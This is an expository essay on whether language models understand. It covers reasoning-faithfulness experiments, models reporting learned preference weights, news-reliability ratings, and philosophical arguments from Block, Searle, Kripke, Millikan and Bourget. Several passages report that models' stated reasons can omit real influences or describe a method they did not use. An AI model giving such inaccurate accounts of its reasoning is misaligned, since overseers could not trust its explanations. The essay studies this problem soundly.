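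Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If a mistake in the third step changes the answer, the model must be using that step. If the answer stays the same, it may have been fixed before that step, or the model may have detected the mistake and disregarded it. Reasoning that affects the answer can still leave out a hint that influenced the reasoning.

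### Models that report hidden weights

The evidence so far suggests that models explain themselves poorly, but most of it concerns what they mention without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models directly how much weight they gave each consideration, as Morris and colleagues did with people.

They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats, which differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. A computer gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

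score = w₁ × attribute 1 + w₂ × attribute 2 + … + w₅ × attribute 5

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices as each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the characters' weights, so the models had learned the weights well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

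| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reported weights and the weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the same model before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o used. At 0.74, they account for about 55%. The second row shows that common sense can't explain this success, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

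For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This kind of training also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught them. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret because the models' untrained preferences probably follow common sense, and a model could learn to report sensible preferences more accurately without learning anything about itself.

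The models can't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth may also have taught them to describe his preferences without examining how they choose. For example, they may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used this both to choose for him and to describe him.

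If a model's choices and its reports depend on the same stored preferences, the reports are evidence of what influences the choices, whether or not we call this self-knowledge. A stricter test would be to change one of those preferences by intervening on the model's activity. If its choices changed and its reports didn't, the reports would have to depend on something else.

This experiment is convincing because the weights were random. Claude Opus 4.8 listed the points of the Geneva score perfectly for Heston and Hwang, but it could have learned them from medical texts. No text contained Macbeth's weights, so GPT-4o could report them only because of what it had learned from the choices.

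### Judging the news by its wording

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and his colleagues think that language models don't judge, even when they reach the same verdicts as people. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared how six language models, experts and ordinary people rated the reliability of news outlets. The models often matched the experts, but the study suggests that the models may have relied on associations between words where a person would think about context or apply standards. It calls the resulting danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

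An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives detailed results for three of the models, which were given text from the homepages of 2,302 outlets. Their ratings matched those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, for 85% to 97% of the outlets NewsGuard considers unreliable. The models did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly classified a third of these as unreliable. The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings. For unreliable outlets, these were often words like "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and for reliable ones they included "neutral tone" and "local news".

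In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes the comparison of models with 50 people. The people's justifications referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He concludes that models match people's answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

This goes further than the evidence allows. The keywords and justifications are stated reasons, and a model whose explanation of addition describes the schoolbook method when it calculates another way could also give inaccurate reasons for its rating of a newspaper. People can misreport their reasons too, as when a reader cites an outlet's record but was put off by its capital letters. To find out what influenced the model or the reader, researchers would have to vary a page's wording and its facts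 separately.

Even if this experiment showed that the models rely mostly on wording, their verdicts could still be sound, because wording can be good evidence. If 90% of unreliable outlets and 10% of reliable ones use sensational language, that language has a weight of log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95, in favour of unreliability. A person who looked up each outlet's record of corrections might judge the same pages no more accurately.

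The difference would matter when wording no longer indicated reliability. A site that published invented stories in a neutral tone would gain 0.95 in its favour from a cue that, like the previous clot at the clinic, no longer meant anything. Someone who checked the stories could still discover that they were invented. *Decoding AI Judgment* found one sign of such a problem. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models were much more likely to misclassify right-leaning ones than left-leaning or centrist ones. This suggests that political language affected ratings that were supposed to be about reliability, although NewsGuard's own judgments can be disputed.

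*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines epistemia independently of how often a model is wrong. By that definition, a reader who trusts a model because it writes well has made a mistake even if the model is right. This is a reasonable criticism of the reader, who resembles Roxanne trusting her fuel gauge without checking the tank, but it doesn't show that the model's verdict is unsound. Another reader could trust the same model because it had done well in tests.

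Quattrociocchi also writes that a model can't check its output against the world. This may be true of a model that works from its training alone, but not of one that can search for an outlet's past corrections and change its rating. The earlier version of the study describes a set-up in which models retrieve outside information to revise their ratings.

### What an explanation can establish

If a language model recommends the blood thinner and explains that the patient has had a clot before, anyone can check the medical literature to see whether a previous clot makes another more likely. If it does, there is a good reason for the recommendation, even if the model came up with the explanation after deciding. The explanation of 36 plus 59 is useful in the same way, because a reader can use it to check the answer even if the model didn't add the numbers that way.

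The explanation also shows that the model can connect a previous clot with the need for treatment. For Alison Hills, being able to explain something in one's own words is part of understanding it, so this is some evidence of understanding. The evidence would be stronger if the model could also explain why a previous clot doesn't help a doctor distinguish between patients at a clinic where every patient has had one. But a model can have this ability without using it to decide. Stronger evidence comes from experiments like the one in which Templeton and colleagues increased the activity of a feature for addition, which changed both Claude's answer and its explanation.

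To find out whether the previous clot affected this recommendation, a tester has to remove it from the notes and run the model again. The tester can start with the reasons in the model's explanation, but the explanation may leave out other influences. A careful tester would therefore also change things that no doctor would give as a reason, such as the order of the facts or the opinion of a senior colleague. Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision like this, but a hospital could give many doctors the same written case with the facts in different orders. If their recommendations differed depending on the order, it must have influenced some of them, even if every doctor sincerely denied it.

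## Whether a complete mechanistic account would show that the system understands

Suppose researchers had traced every step in a language model that advises on blood thinners. Given any patient's notes, they could say which parts of the model would activate, how much each fact would count, and why the model would recommend starting the drug or waiting. They would know whether it weighs the facts and whether its stated reasons are its real ones. They could still ask whether it understands that the patient may have a clot. Some philosophers think the researchers would already have the answer, while others think they would need a further theory or had been studying the wrong thing.

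### A machine that looks up every reply

The nurse's scoring sheet covers four facts, each present or absent, so there are only 16 combinations. The hospital could replace the sheet with a card that lists a recommendation for each combination. The nurse would then get the same answers without adding up a score.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine repeats the search with all three lines. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

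Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers his method will stop treating the games as evidence that he is clever. Block is writing about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but the example also applies to understanding. If a doctor asked the machine why a beta-blocker makes a normal pulse less reassuring, it would give a good explanation without relating the drug to the pulse.

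Block allows that a system could be intelligent without working as people do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do, and then found that their minds worked quite differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only one kind of mechanism. He also denies that a machine's cleverness always belongs to its builders. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make up its own joke, whereas one of the programmers must have thought of any joke in the table.

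Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table would need 10³⁰ conversations to cover ten turns, and after 27 turns it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But a language model with a trillion weights can't contain such a table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way.

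A sceptic can still say that the model relies on superficial statistics about which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz reply that networks usually become simpler inside when they begin to handle new cases, which is hard to explain if they only accumulate word counts. This is good evidence against the sceptic for the networks in which researchers have observed the simplification, but it doesn't show how a model produced any particular reply about beta-blockers.

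On Block's view, a complete mechanistic account could show that a system does not understand, but it couldn't yet show that one does because, as he admits, he can't say exactly what "richness" the table's processing lacks. People who regard understanding as an organised way of using information think the table lacks connections between pieces of information. If they are right, a complete account would settle whether a system understands once they had specified which connections count, as Beckmann and Queloz try to do with their three kinds of understanding.

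### The man in the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program could be enough for understanding, however well organised. He was responding to researchers who said that a program like Roger Schank's, which answered questions about stories, literally understood the stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had general information about restaurants.

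Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to others. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

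Block's machine depends on a crude method, but the rules in Searle's room can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, including the rules that researchers find in a language model. If Searle is right, no discovery about the model's program could show that the model understands.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a person can have a hollow tooth without being hollow. Something in Searle might therefore understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

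Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second understander is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. That is a fair reply to somebody who relies on the answers alone, but a defender of organised use would also point to how the rules produce them, for example by keeping track of who ordered the hamburger and what state it was in. Searle would still find it absurd that a man and some memorised rules could contain an understanding the man knows nothing about.

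There is reason to doubt this reaction. Llama-3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and does roughly two calculations with each to produce one token. A man doing one calculation a second would need about 500 years per token. He certainly wouldn't understand Chinese, but picturing him tells us little about a system of that size.

Others say the room lacks contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the field remains "deeply divided" over whether language models understand. It also describes Stevan Harnad's version of the worry about contact with the world, which is that a system that defines symbols only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The robot reply to Searle therefore puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols, and that he might move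 the robot's arm without knowing it had one.

He also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes his main claim, since the reply adds something to the program. This matters even if the reply succeeds, because if understanding "clot" requires the right connections with clots, a complete account of what happens inside a model would settle the question only when combined with an account of how the model is connected to patients.

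In another reply, a program simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with a man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each connection in the brain. He thinks the pipes would copy the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

Searle thinks machines can understand, because brains are machines. He considers it an empirical question whether something made of other materials could understand, like whether anything but chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. But the comparison assumes that understanding is like photosynthesis, which is in dispute. A simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, while a simulation of someone adding numbers does produce the sum. We would need to know whether understanding is more like photosynthesis or addition.

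On Searle's view, a full description of a model's program would not show that the model understands. A full physical description might, if we had a theory of which physical causes produce understanding. Searle offers no such theory, so we wouldn't know what to look for.

### Which rule a device is following

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a different difficulty. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

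x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

On that reading, you should have answered 5. You can't refute the sceptic by pointing to your past answers, because they fit both rules. You can't appeal to instructions you once gave yourself either, because those also need interpreting, and further instructions for interpreting them lead to a regress like the Tortoise's. Your disposition to give sums as answers doesn't show that you meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anybody to add.

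The same problem arises for machines. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 can receive 12,769 different sums (113 × 113). Suppose it gets all of them right except 55 + 71, for which it gives 12 instead of 13. It may be adding and making one mistake, or perfectly following a rule that differs from addition in one case. A complete account of its workings would explain the 12 just as well as the other answers. Kripke argues that we can call something a malfunction only if we have already assumed what the machine is supposed to compute.

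One could naturally explain the network's error as one-off interference with a circuit that adds by rotation. That explanation is less convincing for Llama3-8B's arithmetic, where the same collection of rules of thumb produces both the right answers and the wrong ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that the problem applies to the contents of thoughts as well as to words and sums. If nothing determined what a model's representation of a heart rate was supposed to stand for, we couldn't distinguish a model that misunderstood heart rates from one that perfectly understood something slightly different. But Kripke's sceptic says the same about the doctor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she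 means. The argument therefore gives us no reason to think that people understand and machines don't.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, replies that history determines the rule. A male hoverfly intercepts passing females by turning according to where their image falls on his retina and how fast it moves:

turn = angle of the image − one tenth of its angular velocity ± 180°

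Under the rule hoverflies use to chase females, an image at 60° that moves at 100° a second requires a turn of 130°. Hoverflies also chase pebbles and distant birds this way, and an injured one may be unable to turn at all. But this is still the rule they are supposed to follow, because following it led their ancestors to females, which explains why the mechanism exists.

A sceptic could add an exception to the rule, such as doing nothing when the image moves clockwise at between 500° and 510° a second. Millikan says this exception would not help explain the success of the ancestors that caught females, even if none of them had ever met that case. Learning can create new rules in the same way. A rat that becomes ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding that taste, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before.

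Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who apply this idea to language models. Training preserves internal states because of their effects, so it can give those states functions. A state with a function can be wrong. On this account, the network's 12 is a mistake because training favoured the circuit for its correct sums.

It is harder to say what training selects for in a language model. If training rewards only predicting text, a model that repeats a common medical error may be doing what it was selected to do. Further training on correct answers would change this, but the model's function would then depend on what its trainers rewarded.

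An account of how a system works now also leaves out its history. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained and the other assembled by chance. They would go through the same steps, but on Millikan's view only the trained one could make a mistake. Many people find this hard to believe. If we accept it, we need the system's history as well as its complete mechanism to settle what its states stand for. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the system understands, since the hoverfly presumably follows its rule without understanding anything about it.

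### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

Some philosophers think asking for a mechanism is the wrong way to ask about understanding. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguishes explanations of what a person does from explanations of what goes on in her parts. A woman pulls her hand off a hot stove because it hurts. If we ask how she knows it hurts, Dennett thinks there is nothing more to say about her as a person. We can describe her nerves and brain, but then we are no longer talking about pain, which only the person feels.

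A doctor may start a drug because the patient has had a clot before. That explanation gives her reason and presents her decision as sensible. An account of her neurons explains how her body was able to produce the decision, but doesn't mention reasons. In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), John McDowell similarly argues that explaining how an animal's parts work tells us what enables it to be aware of its surroundings, but not what that awareness is. Applied to understanding, this implies that a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't by itself settle whether a system understood. To decide that, we would have to ask whether its conduct made sense as a response to reasons.

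The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of explanation are not independent. We stop saying that Jones moved his knight to threaten the queen once we learn that he was copying a grandmaster. If somebody had been telling the doctor what to say through an earpiece, we would take back what we had said about her reasons. McDowell can reply that we had discovered the absence of something necessary for having those reasons. That is a fair answer, but it means that learning a system's mechanism can at least show that the system doesn't understand.

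In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers build systems that record an AI system's beliefs and goals from moment to moment. Ideally, the record would also include the system's reasons for each belief and the mechanism responsible for it. For a model that recommended the drug, it might list the belief that the patient has had a clot, the conclusion it supported, and the activity in the model that corresponded to each. To produce such a record, researchers would need a theory that connects activity with beliefs. Without one, they could know the complete mechanism and still be unable to list the system's reasons.

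### Understanding as conscious grasp

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) says that grasping something means having it in mind as a conscious experience. He describes Jane, a smoker who has known for years that smoking is dangerous. When a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, Jane finally grasps the danger and quits, although she has learned nothing new about the risks. Bourget thinks she can now take into account a fact that had never fully entered her mind, and that the change is not only emotional.

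Bourget's main opponents, including Alison Hills and Stephen Grimm, explain grasping by what a person can infer or do. Bourget replies that somebody who has never seen colours could draw as many correct inferences about red as anyone else and still not grasp what red is. He also says he can reason perfectly well from the fact that the Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and can infer, for instance, that the Sun would make a bad tennis ball. But he thinks nothing in his mind would have felt different if the number had been ten times larger.

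The colour example is persuasive, but the Sun example is less so. Someone who believed the larger number would conclude that about 13 million Earths would fit into the Sun, instead of 1.3 million. The two beliefs have different implications, even if they feel the same.

Bourget also has a more technical objection. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, and a person can infer only finitely many of them. If we measure people's grasp of a statement by the share of its consequences they can infer, everyone scores zero. This refutes that particular measure, but teachers measure understanding differently, by choosing relevant questions and counting the right answers.

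Jane's case doesn't favour either side, because what changed was partly what she did with the information. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget acknowledges that it isn't obvious what changes in experience in some other cases, such as when a philosophy student finally sees why a puzzling claim has to be true. He hopes that all these cases share one natural feature, but perhaps they don't, and people use "grasp" for two things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes this kind of distinction between functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

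Like Bourget, McSweeney argues in *Why Mary Left Her Room* that grasping is a matter of experience rather than inference. But this view depends on whether people are conscious of concepts themselves or only of the words, images and feelings that accompany them. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* (Kemmerer, 2015) describes a centuries-old debate about this.

Bourget says that most people hardly grasp statistics about world poverty. A doctor may grasp a probability of 0.86 no better, but she can still weigh it against the risk of bleeding. So if he is right about grasping, weighing information probably doesn't require grasping it or fully understanding it.

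Bourget's view also turns the question about understanding into one about consciousness. Researchers with a complete account of a model would know whether it understood only if they could tell from the account whether it had the relevant experiences. They might find that information about the clot was available to the model for reasoning and report, which philosophers call access consciousness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says its results could count as evidence of this but don't directly address phenomenal consciousness (raw subjective experience), which is the kind Bourget means.

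Research on people has a similar problem. Scientists usually learn what people experience by asking them, so they struggle to separate what makes a state conscious from what makes it reportable. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to choose between theories of it, and that consciousness might still seem mysterious even if we had a good theory. On Bourget's view, then, a complete mechanistic account couldn't settle whether a model understands without a theory of consciousness that we don't have.

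The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject the connection between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

### Whether people would pass

Nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a person who understands something, or even of a monkey that weighs shapes as evidence. We credit a doctor with understanding because of what she says and does. One reply that Searle considers is that we should therefore treat a computer the same way. He answers that the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That distinction is reasonable in philosophy, but a hospital choosing a model does need a way to tell whether it understands.

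Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his lookup machine, but he says he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent after all. This seems the right reaction. We are more confident that people understand things than we are in any theory of how they do it, so we would give up the theory first. There is no similar agreement that language models understand things, so any theory we apply to them needs support from something other than our judgments about them.

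It is fair to ask for more evidence that the model understands than that the doctor does. Each of us has our own understanding as evidence, and other people have brains like ours. A language model lacks such a brain, and it has learned from enormous amounts of text by people who understood what they were writing, so it could sound as if it understood whether or not it did.

It would be unfair to ask a mechanistic account of a system for something that no account of a brain could provide. Searle comes close to asking for this when he discusses a robot that behaves exactly like a person. He accepts that we would naturally credit the robot with a mind, but says we should stop if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Yet if neuroscientists explained everything a doctor did by describing her neurons, we wouldn't conclude that she had no mind. Searle would say that neurons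 have the right causal powers and programs don't, but he can't yet say what those powers are.

### Testing a theory that connects mechanisms with beliefs

The missing theory would let us infer what a system thinks from facts about how it works. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis described the problem with an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis didn't regard this as a real-life task, since nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly all the equivalent information about a language model.

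He thinks we ought to be able to work out a model's beliefs and goals if we knew everything about its calculations and surroundings and had a complete theory of what gives mental states their content. Nobody is close to having such a theory. Most candidates explain a state's content by information (what the state reliably correlates with), by use (what it leads the system to act on), or by both.

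A system can carry information that it doesn't use. The amber lamp on the hospital computer carries information about the total on the scoring sheet, but nothing uses the lamp. In a less artificial case, a probe could read Kawada and Kellis's last-digit check in Llama, although the model didn't seem to use it.

Beliefs are a good place to begin testing these theories, because it is easier to say what a belief should do than what understanding should do. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) warns that a model can store information, and even represent the world, without believing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four requirements, which a model's internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

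| Requirement | What it would mean for a state that marks statements as true or false |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on settled questions that the model should know about |
| Coherence | If it marks "the patient has had a clot" as true, it marks the denial as false |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for medicine, geography and arithmetic |
| Use | What the model writes depends on it |

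Applying the requirements has already exposed a mistake. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on denials such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other denials. The probes were therefore not detecting a general mark of truth.

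Passing this test wouldn't have been enough either. The settled facts researchers use are usually also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe might be detecting one of those properties instead. This is a practical form of Kripke's problem, in which several rules fit all the cases so far. Unlike someone answering Kripke's sceptic, researchers only have to rule out alternatives they have some reason to take seriously. They could test the probe on popular medical myths, which are widely believed but false.

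Changing a belief-like state is a stronger test. Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as someone with that belief would. But Chalmers notes that it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called". A person with the belief would presumably have done both, so the change seems to have affected something narrower than a belief.

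A similar experiment could test a theory on the model that advises about clots. Suppose the theory identifies some activity as the belief that the patient takes a beta-blocker. If researchers switch this activity on, the model should give a normal pulse less weight and mention the drug in its explanation. It should also predict that the patient's pulse would rise if they stopped taking the drug. Its beliefs about the swollen leg should stay the same. A rival theory might pick out different activity, and the researchers could write down each theory's predictions before running the test. They should also test the better theory on people or animals where possible, in case it works only for language models.

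If understanding is an organised way of using information, success would be strong evidence that the model has states that work like beliefs and connects them in the way understanding requires. It wouldn't persuade Bourget, because the model could pass without experiencing anything.

Searle might object that such a theory would attribute beliefs to too many things. He thinks any theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is false, and Chalmers allows that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, though he doubts that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements let us explain why a thermostat falls short of having beliefs without first deciding whether it is conscious. A working thermostat is accurate about the temperature and uses its reading to control the heating. But it can't represent a denial, and it has only one subject to be right or wrong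 about, so it barely begins to meet the requirements of coherence and uniformity.
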